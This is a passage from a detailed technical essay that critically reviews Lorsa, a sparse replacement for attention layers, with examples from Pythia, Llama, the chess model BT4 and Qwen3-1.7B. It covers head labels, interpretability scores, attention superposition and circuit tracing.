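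| Acronym | Predicts the abbreviation of a phrase | Layer 5, head 3,378: attends to the parentheses and the preceding text |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the probability of repeating an earlier word | Layer 8, head 5,963: attends to the previous subject |
| Attention sink | Attends to the start of the text regardless of content | Layer 10, head 4,066: attends to the start-of-text marker |

The Lorsa paper also lists name mover heads, which copy an earlier name when it should come next. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", such a head attends to "Mary" and raises its probability as the next word. The paper gives no example of an individual Lorsa head of this type, so this claim is harder to assess than the others.

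The Lorsa heads are much more specialized than the original ones. Original successor heads also handle acronyms, for instance, while the Lorsa layers have separate heads for succession and acronyms. Lorsa divides induction even more finely. Besides the heads for "you" and for last names, He and colleagues list one for "ve", one for abbreviations, one that works after "and" or "with", and one for Italian text. Other heads respond to "public static" in Java code, to Apple and its products, or to the years of a person's birth and death.

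Much of this narrowness follows from the rank-one design, which would make a Lorsa head narrower than an original induction head even if the model had no matching divisions. It is unclear whether the boundaries between Lorsa heads match boundaries in the model. For example, one head promotes both "Four" and "Five". The head may be a natural unit, or training may have merged two units that a larger layer would separate.

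The labels can also be too coarse to distinguish heads. Three heads in layer 6 are all labeled "abbreviations in parentheses". They may handle different letters or duplicate one another. Comparing their output directions would help show which is true, because heads that promote different letters should write along different directions.

The same limit applies to copy suppression. An original copy suppression head can lower the probability of whichever word it attends to, but the Lorsa example in layer 8 can suppress only one subject or a fixed class such as names or pronouns.

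The attention sink heads are harder to fit into the idea of an attention unit, because it is not obvious what information they transfer. The start-of-text marker can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text. A head that attends only to this marker and itself reads nothing new from the current token has the activation

$$z_i=A_{i1}\,v_1,$$

where $v_1$ is a constant. The only thing that can vary is the attention weight $A_{i1}$. The activation is therefore large when the shared attention pattern finds little else to attend to. The head then adds a fixed vector to the output. It works like a bias that the layer can turn up or down, and the information it provides is about the attention pattern itself.

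*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some evidence that attention sinks are mostly a place to put unused attention. In GPT-2, the share of attention on the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In a model trained to attend sparsely, this share drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward. Lorsa keeps the ordinary softmax, so some of its sink heads may exist for the same reason.

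### Fetching the numbers in 36 + 62

Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B is a more demanding test, because sums have exact answers. For the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found three Lorsa heads that bring information about the first number to the equals sign and three that do the same for the second. To see what each head responds to, they used operand plots, as Ameisen and colleagues had done for transcoder features. Each plot shows one head's activation for every sum of 100 first numbers and 100 second numbers. A head that responds to a range of first numbers produces a band, while one that responds to their last digit produces evenly spaced stripes.

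The researchers also read the same heads from the z patterns of their top activations. The resulting descriptions are similar but looser.

| Number | Layer and head | Condition in the operand plot | Description from z patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16, head 20,791 | 27 to 43 | Near 30 |
| First | 16, head 20,931 | Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Ends in 4 or 6 |
| First | 16, head 20,947 | Last digit 6, 7 or 8 | Ends in 7, sometimes 6 |
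| Second | 15, head 3,646 | Last digit 2 | Ends in 2 |
| Second | 15, head 3,813 | 55 to 99 | From 50 to 99 |
| Second | 15, head 4,001 | 38 to 63 | Near 50 |

The two conditions on the first number's last digit overlap only at 6, and the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6 is 36. For the second number, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, where only 62 ends in 2. He and colleagues conclude that the heads determine both numbers uniquely.

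The looser descriptions do not quite do this, because they would also allow 26 as the first number and 52 as the second. The result therefore depends on the exact limits in the operand plots. It also depends on treating each head as either on or off.

Under the same on-or-off reading, these six heads together identify only one of the 10,000 sums in the grid, 36 + 62. If the first number were 37, the head for last digits 4 to 6 would not activate, which would rule out 36, but the other two heads would still leave 27, 28, 37 and 38. Checking every possibility shows that the three heads for the first number can identify only 36, and the three for the second number only 62. Other sums need other heads, though the strength of each activation may narrow the choice further.

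It is also unsurprising that every condition allows the right number, because the example includes only heads that are active on this prompt. It is more informative that three heads are enough to determine each number, though this might be less striking if they were picked from all the active heads because together they gave a unique answer.

Whether the intersection is a mechanism depends on how the model uses these activations. The six heads move information about the two numbers to the equals sign but do not add the numbers, so later layers would have to combine the information to get 98. Those layers might never recover 36 and 62 as separate numbers, because the last digits 6 and 2 determine the last digit of the answer and the ranges give its approximate size. In that case, the intersection would show that enough information had reached the equals sign, but not how the model uses it.

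He et al. identified the arithmetic family using path patching, which is evidence that the heads in it affect the answer. A more specific test would be to switch off the head for last digits 6 to 8. The other two heads would then allow 34, 35 and 36, so if the model combines the conditions as described, some probability should move from 98 to 96 and 97. If the probability instead spread over unrelated answers, the conditions would describe well when the heads are active but poorly explain how the model computes the sum.

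The conditions may also originate outside attention. A Lorsa head can read "last digit 4 to 6" from a token only if the token's representation already encodes that condition, at least roughly, as a direction. Earlier layers may have computed it, in which case the Lorsa head only moves it. He et al. observe that related SAE features follow very similar rules, and that earlier research found comparable rules in individual neurons. This makes it more likely that Llama really represents numbers this way, but it does not show that attention produces the rules.

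The same heads behave differently with other operations:

- Head 3,646 in layer 15 responds in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplications by 2 or 12, and in divisions by 2.
- Head 2,668 in the same layer ignores addition and subtraction. It responds to multiplication by 3, 6, 30 or 60 and to division by numbers around 3 or 30.
- Head 2,945 also ignores addition and subtraction, and responds when the second number is 7, 11 or a multiple of either.

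In subtractions, head 3,646 cannot always attend to the second number, because the smaller number may come first. Some part of the model must compare the two numbers before or while the head attends.

Head 3,648 responds in additions when the second number ends in 4, but it also activates strongly on a report about a football team playing in a 4-4-2 formation, so "arithmetic head" is only a partial description. The hyphens may resemble minus signs, or the head may respond more generally to a 4 among other numbers. An operand plot contains only sums, so it cannot show how the head behaves on ordinary text.

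### Heads that follow a topic

Some Lorsa heads in Llama attend from every later token in a sentence back to a few keywords. One picks out words related to the presidency. He et al. found others for alcohol addiction, dynamical systems, medication instructions and terms of service. They call these heads thematic anchors and suggest that the heads keep the topic available throughout the text, so that the model favours vocabulary and sentence structures that suit the topic.

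A head can keep a topic available in this way only if its keywords score much higher than everything else. Suppose one keyword has a score of 7 and every other token a score of 0. With 100 other tokens, the keyword gets a share of

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7+100}\approx 0.92$$

of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens, its share falls to 0.52, and the activation falls with it. Repeating the keyword raises the share again but cannot push it above one. If the value is the same at each mention, the activation therefore measures how much of the attention goes to the topic and does not count the mentions.

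The evidence for these heads comes from inspecting their z patterns, which show where the activation comes from but not how it affects later predictions. He and colleagues describe the proposed function as hypothetical. They believe the heads are related to SAE features that stay active across many neighbouring tokens, which fits the idea of a persistent topic signal. But such a signal could also help later attention layers find relevant words, or have little effect.

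One could test the proposal by removing the presidency head's output after the keyword and measuring the probabilities of words such as "election" and "veto". These probabilities should fall more than those of equally common words from other topics. Removing another head with a similar activation would serve as a control, because any removal disturbs the model somewhat. Path patching would need to include effects through later attention heads, because the signal may guide them.

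### Induction within a token

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a type called subtoken induction heads, which He and colleagues say work at the level of characters instead of tokens. In an example from an unofficial online summary of the paper, a text contains " Marion" as one token and later the token "M", after which the head predicts "arion".

A tokeniser may divide the same word differently depending on what precedes it. For example, " Marion" with a leading space may be a single token, while "Marion" without the space may become "M" followed by "arion". If the single-token form appears first and the split form later, ordinary induction fails. It works by finding an earlier "M" and copying the next token, but the earlier text contains neither "M" nor "arion" as a token.

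A subtoken head's query and key must match "M" with a word that begins with M, and the head must attend to that word itself instead of the token after it. The value then has to detect " Marion", and the output has to promote the rest of the word. These steps require information about the spelling of " Marion", which language models have to learn during training because they receive tokens as whole units.

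Completing "M" as "artin" after an earlier " Martin" would probably require another head, although both heads could share an attention pattern focused on words that begin with the current letter.

A single correct completion would not show that a head matches characters. The head might promote "arion" after every "M" because Marion is a common name. If it is a true subtoken head, removing the earlier " Marion" should make its activation disappear. Replacing that name with one that starts with a different letter would test the attention pattern, and should reduce attention to the name. Replacing it with another M name would test the value, and should leave attention high but reduce the activation.

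*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy text token by token, and so depend on spelling, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words by their meaning. Patching the outputs of the concept heads revealed language-independent word representations that the model uses in translation.

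## Testing interpretability and the link to the original heads

The researchers chose the heads described so far, so these examples can't show how many other heads are equally easy to describe. The team therefore also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, score randomly chosen heads of Pythia-160M, and compared them with SAEs of the same size trained on attention outputs.

### Scoring a head by prediction

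The procedure adapts one that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. GPT-4o first receives eight texts that activate the head strongly, with the activation at each token, and summarizes in one sentence what the tokens have in common. It then receives only this sentence and eight texts without activations, and predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. Four of these texts come from the head's top activations and four are random.

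A good explanation should lead to predictions that match the real activations. The OpenAI procedure measures this match by correlation. If a head's activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and GPT-4o predicts 0, 5, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.87. Correlation ignores differences in scale, but the incorrect 5 at the second token lowers the score.

The first version of the test checks whether one can say when a head activates. He and colleagues ran a second version, using z patterns, that checks whether one can also say where the activation comes from. They showed GPT-4o how much each earlier token contributed to a head's strongest activations and had it describe what the head attends from and to. GPT-4o then predicted the contributions for a marked token in another text. For SAE features, they used direct feature attribution instead of the z pattern.

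Each group had 100 heads or 100 features. There were 24 comparisons, covering 12 layers and two kinds of evidence. At the 5% significance level, Lorsa scored higher in 6, the SAE scored higher in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

### Parity, with some uncertainty

Even if the two methods were equally interpretable in every layer, 24 tests at the 5% level would produce 1.2 significant differences on average. The chance of at least one would be

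$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%.$$

If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce nine or more such differences about once in 800,000 attempts. The tests are probably not fully independent, because both kinds of evidence concern the same layers, but some of the differences are very likely real.

The comparisons do not consistently favour Lorsa, however. It wins six of the nine, and nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time. One of the six wins could also easily be a false positive, because He and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of tests.

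The 15 ties do not prove equality either. With 100 heads and 100 features, a t-test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it would often miss a smaller one. He and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable and, in the abstract of the ICLR version, claim parity. Both descriptions fit the data if parity means no large or consistent difference.

Scores fell in deeper layers for both Lorsa and the SAE. He et al. suggest that heads and features there may be more polysemantic, or that GPT-4o may handle connections between distant tokens poorly. If the second explanation is right, deep heads whose z patterns are confined to nearby tokens should still score high. If polysemanticity is the cause, sorting a head's top texts into clusters and explaining each cluster separately should improve the scores.

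### What the scores miss

Neither version tests what a head writes, so an explanation can predict every activation of a head and still be wrong about which words the head makes more likely. The scores also don't explain why the head attends where it does.

In the z-pattern version, the instructions rule out negative numbers. A token that lowers a head's activation has a negative contribution, so GPT-4o cannot predict that contribution correctly even if its explanation is right.

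Scoring heads one at a time can't detect duplicates. For instance, the three heads labelled "abbreviations in parentheses" could each get a high score with the same one-sentence explanation. The scores also provide little information about weak activations, since the explanation and half of the test rely on the strongest ones.

Matching SAEs is also less demanding than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues found that barely trained SAEs do almost as well on several common evaluations. The experiment has no control group of Lorsa heads with random value and output directions, which would show how much of the score comes from training. It also has no group of original heads, so it doesn't directly measure how much easier Lorsa heads are to understand than the heads they replace. That improvement is the main reason for training Lorsa heads.

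### Tracing a Lorsa head to the original heads

If Lorsa separates units spread over several heads, some Lorsa heads should draw on more than one original head. He et al. measure this with oblique projection, which expresses an original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa heads' outputs.

Suppose a layer has two original heads and two active Lorsa heads, E and F. At some token, E writes (4, 0) and F writes (2, 2).

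| | Output | Share of E | Share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head 1 | (5, 1) | 1 | ½ |
| Original head 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | ½ |
| Sum | (6, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The first row means that (5, 1) is all of (4, 0) plus half of (2, 2), so E comes entirely from original head 1 and F comes equally from both original heads. The shares in each column add to one because the original heads and the Lorsa heads have the same total output.

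A perpendicular projection would not work here because E and F do not write at right angles. Part of F's output points along E's direction, and the projection would count that part as E's. Projecting the two original outputs onto E's direction gives 1.25 and 0.25 times E, which add up to 1.5 times E rather than E. An oblique projection moves parallel to F instead. Starting from (5, 1), it subtracts half of F and arrives at (4, 0), which is exactly E.

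In Pythia-160M, at most 64 Lorsa heads are active at a token, so their directions cannot span the 768-dimensional space, and some of each original head's output remains unassigned. Lorsa's total output also differs somewhat from the original, so a Lorsa head's shares add up to only approximately one. He et al. average the results over more than a million tokens.

They also project in the other direction, expressing each Lorsa head's output through the outputs of the original heads, which can give a different answer. In the example, F is exactly twice the output of original head 2, while E is the output of head 1 minus that of head 2. So whether F combines two original heads or comes from only one depends on the direction of the projection.

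### A quarter or a half

To count how many original heads a Lorsa head draws on, He and colleagues find the smallest number whose contributions together exceed 90%. Their wording suggests they use the first kind of projection, which gives one original head for E and two for F. Across Pythia-160M, about half of the Lorsa heads need only one original head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the rest need more. The proportions show no clear trend across layers.

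By this count, half of the Lorsa heads draw on several original heads. The main text of the April 2025 paper gives the figure quoted earlier, about 25%, but cites the same appendix that reports the half. About a quarter of Lorsa heads draw on exactly two original heads and about a quarter on three or more, so the 25% may refer to one of these groups. An unofficial online summary of He and colleagues' ICLR version repeats the 25%, while the ICLR abstract mentions a study of the correlation with original heads but gives no figure. The appendix's figure is more reliable because the appendix defines the count and gives the whole distribution.

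Even so, the exact share depends on the 90% threshold. A Lorsa head counts as spread if it gets 89% of its output from one original head, but not if it gets 91%. For a rarely active head, the average may be based on only a few dozen of the million tokens, so noise could easily move it across the threshold.

The count also covers only one layer at a time, and Jermyn et al. found signs that attention units span layers. They trained one SAE on the values of the attention heads in layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model together, and compared it with two SAEs trained on one layer each. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. They had picked these layers for their clear induction heads, so other pairs of layers may have less in common. He et al. acknowledge that Lorsa cannot find a unit that spans several layers, because it replaces one layer at a time.

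### Other reasons for a spread

Attention superposition predicts that some units will be spread over several heads, but so do other explanations, such as the redundancy mentioned earlier, in which original heads take turns. If two heads each supply all of a Lorsa head's output in half of the texts, each has an average share of ½. This could explain why the induction head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads. One of the two might respond when a single word matches and the other only when a longer phrase does, as is known to happen with induction heads in GPT-2 small. Lorsa would then have merged two units that the model keeps separate. Reporting the shares for each token, instead of averaging them, would reveal this.

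The top-K limit encourages such merging. Suppose two original heads write the same direction at the same token, one drawing on the text's title and the other on the previous sentence. Two Lorsa heads would take up two of the 64 places, while a single head that attends to both sources would take up one and leave the other for a head that reduces error elsewhere. Training therefore favours the single head, even if the two transfers are separate operations in the original model.

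A model may also use several heads because each original head can read only a small part of the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines heads that attend to the previous token and finds that the parts they read overlap about as little as random ones would. Together, these heads can carry more information from the previous token than any of them could alone. A feature whose direction lies partly in the parts read by two such heads would count as spread across heads, even though the model has not put more units into its heads than they have room for.

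Some models share work between heads even when one head would be enough. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes a one-layer model with two heads. Its input contains two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and the right answer depends on the pair. Head 0 learns to attend to whichever signal token ranks highest in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1 learns the reverse order.

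If the signals are 3 and 4, head 0 attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so it promotes only the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. Head 1 attends to the 4 and, since there is no 1, promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

A commenter on the post objected that an algorithm spread over several heads need not involve superposition, because the analyst may not have understood the algorithm. The authors largely agreed. They confirmed that a single head with at least four dimensions can solve the task, but models with two such heads still split it between them. The commenter made a similar objection to Anthropic's 2023 toy model of conflicting three-token patterns, where one head can make a prediction and a second can cancel it when it does not apply. The later case with five units avoids this objection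 because its two heads cannot solve the task exactly.

In the earlier test with frozen query and key weights, every Lorsa head had to use the attention pattern of a single original head, yet the error rose only slightly. This also suggests that Lorsa rarely depends on blending patterns. A unit spread across original heads could still appear as two Lorsa heads in that layer, but it would take up an extra place in the top K. The single-head comparison by Jermyn and colleagues is stronger evidence for superposition because it measures this extra use.

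### Checking against a known answer

If the heads that Lorsa finds are units of the model, training Lorsa again from different random weights should find most of them again, corresponding to the same original heads. He and colleagues do not report this test, but work on circuits in Pythia models gives a reason to try it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted for the same copying task differ in structure but share a core. This core includes every head that the study labels as an induction head in Pythia-1B, and seven out of eight in Pythia-410M. The circuits' size also depends on the extraction method, since one method needs 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as another to match the model's behaviour about equally well. Heads that recur across several Lorsa runs might form a similar core.

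Recurrence would not rule out a bias that affects every run, such as the tendency of top-K to merge heads. Detecting such a bias requires a model whose units are known in advance, and we have no real language model like that. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* describes the difficulty: a head may look uninterpretable because it does several jobs, because it is part of a computation spread over several heads, or only because the analyst chose the wrong decomposition.

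The study avoids this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences. Several hidden factors generate each sequence, and the model has to keep a separate estimate of each one. The correct update for every factor is known, and the factors occupy perpendicular parts of the residual stream, so no two share a direction. Even so, the heads often do not divide up by factor. Some specialise in one factor, some combine to handle a factor, and some contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the sequences and the course of training. The correct update fixes only the sum of the heads' contributions, so the model can divide the work in many ways.

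This supports Lorsa's choice to imitate the output of the whole layer instead of each original head. It also means that a unit may be spread over several original heads by an accident of training, even if it didn't need more than one. Models of this kind would allow a direct test, which He and colleagues did not carry out. One could train Lorsa on a model where each factor has its own head and measure what share of Lorsa heads still draw on several original heads. If that share were close to the half found in Pythia-160M, the Pythia result would not be evidence of attention superposition.

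## Using the heads to trace computation through a model

A label describes what activates a head. Tracing a computation also requires knowing which earlier parts of the model caused the activation and which later parts it influences. OpenMOSS has used Lorsa heads to trace computations in a two-layer transformer, a chess model and the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

### A head as a node in a graph

In a circuit graph, each node is usually one feature at one token, and each edge gives the direct influence of one node on another. A Lorsa head fits this format because its activation is a single number. The z pattern divides that number exactly among the attended tokens, and one can divide each token's share further. The residual stream at token $j$ is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. If transcoders and Lorsa layers stand in for those layers, the sum consists of features $u$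 with strengths $f_{u,j}$ and directions $d_u$, plus an error $\varepsilon_j$ for whatever the replacements miss. With the attention weights and the normalisation held fixed, and leaving out biases,

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\Big(\sum_u f_{u,j}\,(d_u\cdot w_v^h)+\varepsilon_j\cdot w_v^h\Big).$$

An earlier Lorsa head is included in this sum like any other feature, with its activation as $f$ and its output direction as $d$. In the worked example, head A gave token 2 a weight of 0.7 and read a value of 5 there. If 3 of the 5 came from an earlier Lorsa head, 1.5 from the token's embedding and 0.5 from the error, the three edges into head A have strengths of 2.1, 1.05 and 0.35, which add up to token 2's contribution of 3.5.

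Graphs that replace only the MLPs also hold attention patterns fixed, as in Ameisen and colleagues' method and, more recently, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). In such a graph, one edge between two transcoder features at different tokens combines all the routes information may take through the original heads in the layers between them. Lorsa represents each transfer as a node that researchers can label and remove.

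### Explaining where a head attends

The linear split takes $A_{ij}$ as given, so the attention pattern needs its own explanation. The score behind it multiplies a query by a key, and both are sums over features. Leaving out errors and rotary embeddings,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{QK}}}\sum_{u,v} f_{u,i}\,f_{v,j}\,(W_Q d_u)^\top(W_K d_v).$$

Each term in the score belongs to a pair of features, one at the attending (query) token and one at the attended token. Summing the terms for all pairs that contain a given query feature gives that feature's total contribution to the score.

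The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a large term does not always explain the attention. Suppose that at the second "Harry", the pair "current token is 'Harry'" and "previous token is 'Harry'" adds 6 to the score of "Potter" and nothing to the scores of other tokens. Another pair adds 10 to the score of every token. The second pair contributes more to "Potter" but has no effect on where the head attends. To explain the attention, one therefore has to compare each pair's contributions across tokens.

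### Induction in a two-layer transformer

He and colleagues combined both kinds of analysis in their two-layer transformer. They followed influence back through Lorsa heads and transcoder features, and used pairs of features to explain the attention patterns. This gave them a graph of the induction circuit. For "Harry Potter … Harry", a trace of this kind has four steps:

1. The raised score of "Potter" leads back to a second-layer Lorsa head that is active at the second "Harry".
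2. The head's z pattern leads to the earlier "Potter", where its value vector reads the token's identity.
3. The attention score leads to a matching pair, "current token is 'Harry'" in the query and "previous token is 'Harry'" in the key.
4. The key feature leads back to a first-layer Lorsa head at "Potter", whose z pattern points to the first "Harry".

A graph that fixes the attention patterns and doesn't trace how queries and keys produce them would stop after the second step. It would show that the earlier "Potter" matters, but not what made the model attend to it.

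He and colleagues write that they failed to observe more interesting behaviours, or any graphs involving transcoder features, and blame the model's limited capability. In the abstract of the ICLR version, they describe the attempt as revealing "clean global circuits". Recovering the induction circuit, which researchers had known about in two-layer models since 2021, is a sensible first check. It shows that the method can find a known circuit made of attention heads, but is little evidence that the method can find unknown ones, or circuits in which attention and MLP layers work together.

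### Chess squares as tokens

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies Lorsa to a far more capable model, BT4, from the Leela Chess Zero family of chess models, which learn by playing against themselves. BT4 has 15 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. Its 64 tokens are the squares of the board, and every square can attend to every other, so the z pattern of a Lorsa head shows which squares its information comes from. BT4 scores a move from its representations of the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to.

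Each Lorsa layer has 16,384 heads and keeps 30 of them at each square. The transcoders have the same dimensions. Lin and colleagues trained both on 800 million squares, or 12.5 million positions, from games on the website Lichess. BT4's attention uses a module called Smolgen to represent spatial relations on the board. The Lorsa layers include this module and start with BT4's weights for it and for the queries and keys.

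In every layer, the average length of Lorsa's error is below 0.3 times the average length of the output, and the explained variance is above 0.6. The explained variance is more informative because the output's length includes its constant average, which a bias can supply without any heads. In a layer at both limits, the squared error would be about 9% of the output's squared length but 40% of its variance, so the constant average would account for more than three quarters of the squared length. An explained variance of 0.6 corresponds to an FVU of 40%, well above the roughly 11% reported for a language model. Lorsa's explained variance is lowest in the middle layers.

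### Checking the labels against the board

Three chess players, with Elo ratings from over 1000 to over 2100, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were and how complex a pattern they captured.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa heads | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players did not see the Lorsa heads' z patterns, so that they could not tell the heads from the other features. Lin and colleagues expect that z patterns would have made the heads easier to interpret. MLP neurons are a natural baseline for transcoders but not for Lorsa, and the comparison includes no parts of the original attention heads.

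The rules of chess also allow a stricter test. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of a selection of features and checked it by program. Precision is the share of a head's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule at which the head is active. A head counts as active above 10% of its maximum activation. These are all the Lorsa heads in their list:

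| Layer and head | Active at | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, head 13,740 | Opponent's queen, with information from own queen | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0, head 7,083 | Squares an opponent's rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 1, head 3,938 | Squares next to own king | 100% | 54.9% |
| 1, head 15,014 | Squares next to the enemy king where own queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
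| 5, head 5,460 | Squares own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| 7, head 14,439 | Squares of the same colour as own king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| 7, head 14,502 | Squares own bishop can reach | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| 8, head 9,586 | Squares own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 8, head 16,275 | Squares where an enemy rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |

High precision means more for a narrow rule than for a broad one. Half the squares on the board are the same colour as the king's square, so a head that fired at random would reach 50% precision on that rule. It would do much worse on the knight rule, because a knight can reach at most eight squares. Low recall usually means that the rule is too broad. The head for squares of the king's colour fires on fewer than one in ten of them, so it must depend on something else as well.

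These nine heads, out of about 246,000, show that some Lorsa heads in a chess model have exact, checkable meanings, but they don't show how many do. Lin and colleagues say that some features remain hard to interpret and that language models do not yet label them reliably from board positions.

### Steering a checkmate

Lin and colleagues build a graph for a move using interventions instead of the linear split. They subtract one feature's output from the original model's residual stream, run the rest of the model, and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the 200 most influential features and draw an edge wherever removing one changes a later one's activation by more than 10%. This captures every route by which a feature acts, including its effect on later attention patterns, but does not separate those routes. An edge into a Lorsa head may therefore mean that the earlier feature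 changed where the head attends or what it reads there.

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for Qxd7. This failure is unusual, because BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 guards h7. Three Lorsa heads, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active at h7 and attend to d3. When the researchers cut the attention from h7 to d3 in all three, the heads' activations dropped sharply and the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. This is good evidence that the heads carry information about the bishop's control of h7 and that the model uses it, though over four fifths of the move's probability remained without this connection.

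In a stronger intervention, the researchers subtracted twice each head's output, which reverses the output's sign, and the probability fell to 0.7%. The drop shows that later layers respond strongly to this direction, but it overstates how much the move depends on the heads themselves.

Another test concerns Black's defence. A black rook on f7 protects the knight on g7, but the knight blocks the rook from protecting h7, so head 7,083 in layer 0, which represents the rook's protection, is active at g7 and not at h7. Lin and colleagues copied the head's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected both squares. The probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.32%. At h7, a layer-1 Lorsa head for queen checks supported along a diagonal stopped activating, and the activation of a layer-13 transcoder feature for checkmate squares fell by 31.5%.

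This is the most convincing result of the example, because the intervention affects the features that the label predicts it should. Some doubt remains because the printed rule for this head refers to an opponent's knight, while the label refers to a rook. This may be a misprint, or the head may respond only to knights that a rook protects, in which case copying it onto a pawn creates a state the model doesn't normally encounter. Copying an unrelated head of similar strength to h7 would show how much of the fall comes from the disturbance alone.

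Lin and colleagues also ask why BT4 splits its probability between Qxh7+ and the pawn capture, and trace this to White's own pawn on g2. Removing the transcoder feature for that pawn raised the probability of Qxh7+ to 90.6% and lowered that of the pawn capture to 1.2%. It also moved the activation of head 16,275 in layer 8, which represents threats of check, from g2 to g7. They take this to mean that BT4 now represents g7 as vulnerable and is therefore less likely to open it. But when they copied the head's activation to g7 on the unchanged board, the probability of the pawn capture fell only from 35.78% to 32.58%, less than a tenth of the drop they were trying to explain. Most of the effect must therefore come through other parts of the model.

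### Looking ahead through attention

Two other positions show what attention nodes can add to a graph. In one, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7. Head 7,717 in layer 13 carries to h7 the information that a knight can defend it, and head 3,993 in layer 14 then carries this information to the square that matters for the move. In the other, the model sacrifices a knight on g6 to prepare a rook checkmate from h4. A cluster of features at h4 represents the rook's attack, and head 1,078 in layer 14 helps bring this information back to g6. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found signs of such look-ahead in Leela. The Lorsa heads add inspectable intermediate steps, though each account rests on one position.

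Lin and colleagues then compared graphs across many positions, using attention and MLP features together. They took the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two highest-scoring moves. The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. When BT4 scored one move far above the other, the overlap was 1.63%, or about three features. The model therefore seems to evaluate moves largely in parallel. By the last layer, nearly all the influence on a move comes from features at its starting and target squares. BT4 scores the move from those two squares alone, so attention has to bring information from the rest of the board to them.

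### Qwen3-1.7B

OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models on 12 February 2026, according to *Llamascopium*, the project page of its software library. The team describes them in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. Since April, anyone has been able to use these models to generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. In the graphs, triangles represent Lorsa heads and circles represent transcoder features. When a user selects a triangle, Neuronpedia lists the features that contribute most to the attention score, individually and in query-key pairs.

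Lin, Chanin and Hanna illustrate the tool with a well-known test in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They publish the graph without describing what its Lorsa heads do. To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas, and attention has to move information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. An MLP-only graph leaves the order of these two steps partly unclear, but the attention nodes in this graph could settle it. If a Lorsa head reads a "Texas" direction at the token "Dallas", the model found the state before moving the information. If the head reads only "Dallas" and a "Texas" feature appears later at the end of the prompt, the model moved the city's name first. The query-key pairs should then show whether the head attends to Dallas because it is a city, because the question is about a state, or for some other reason.

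### Operations spread over several layers

The three bishop heads in the chess model point to a problem with all such graphs. If the model carries out an operation across several layers, the graph splits it into several nodes, each of which may look unimportant. For example, if an operation raises a move's probability by 9 points and three heads contribute 3 points each, a 4-point cut-off would remove all three heads.

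Lin and colleagues describe the bishop heads as an example of cross-layer superposition. After adjusting for the model's normalisation, the output directions of the heads in layers 7 and 8 have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The head in layer 1 has similarities of 0.82 and 0.84 with them, compared with 0.17 for random directions. Removing any one of the heads has only a weak effect.

These results show that the heads write similar information, but not that they form one operation. A later layer may restore information that other layers have weakened, and the heads may also be active under different conditions. The labels for layers 7 and 8 are identical, but the rule fits the layer-8 head much better in both precision and recall, so the two heads are not active at exactly the same squares. Comparing their activations over many positions would show whether they work together, activate in different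 cases, or duplicate each other.

For now, researchers can group similar nodes by hand, as Lin and colleagues do when drawing their graphs. He and colleagues suggest that a cross-layer version of Lorsa might be feasible. It would need a rule for combining attention patterns from different layers, which depend on different inputs. Anthropic's team also lists as an open question how far attention features spread across layers, in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

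### The search for composition

The induction circuit depends on composition. The second-layer head uses the first-layer head's output in its keys, so that output determines where the second head attends. He et al. expected Lorsa to reveal many finer-grained examples of such composition, but report that their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that compose through queries or keys failed.

This is consistent with their two-layer result, where they traced a behaviour they already knew. For larger models, they aim to find systematic partnerships that explain attention across texts, which is a much harder search. In Pythia-160M, each of the 66 pairs of layers has about 590,000 combinations of an earlier head's output with a later set of key weights, and many will match fairly well by chance.

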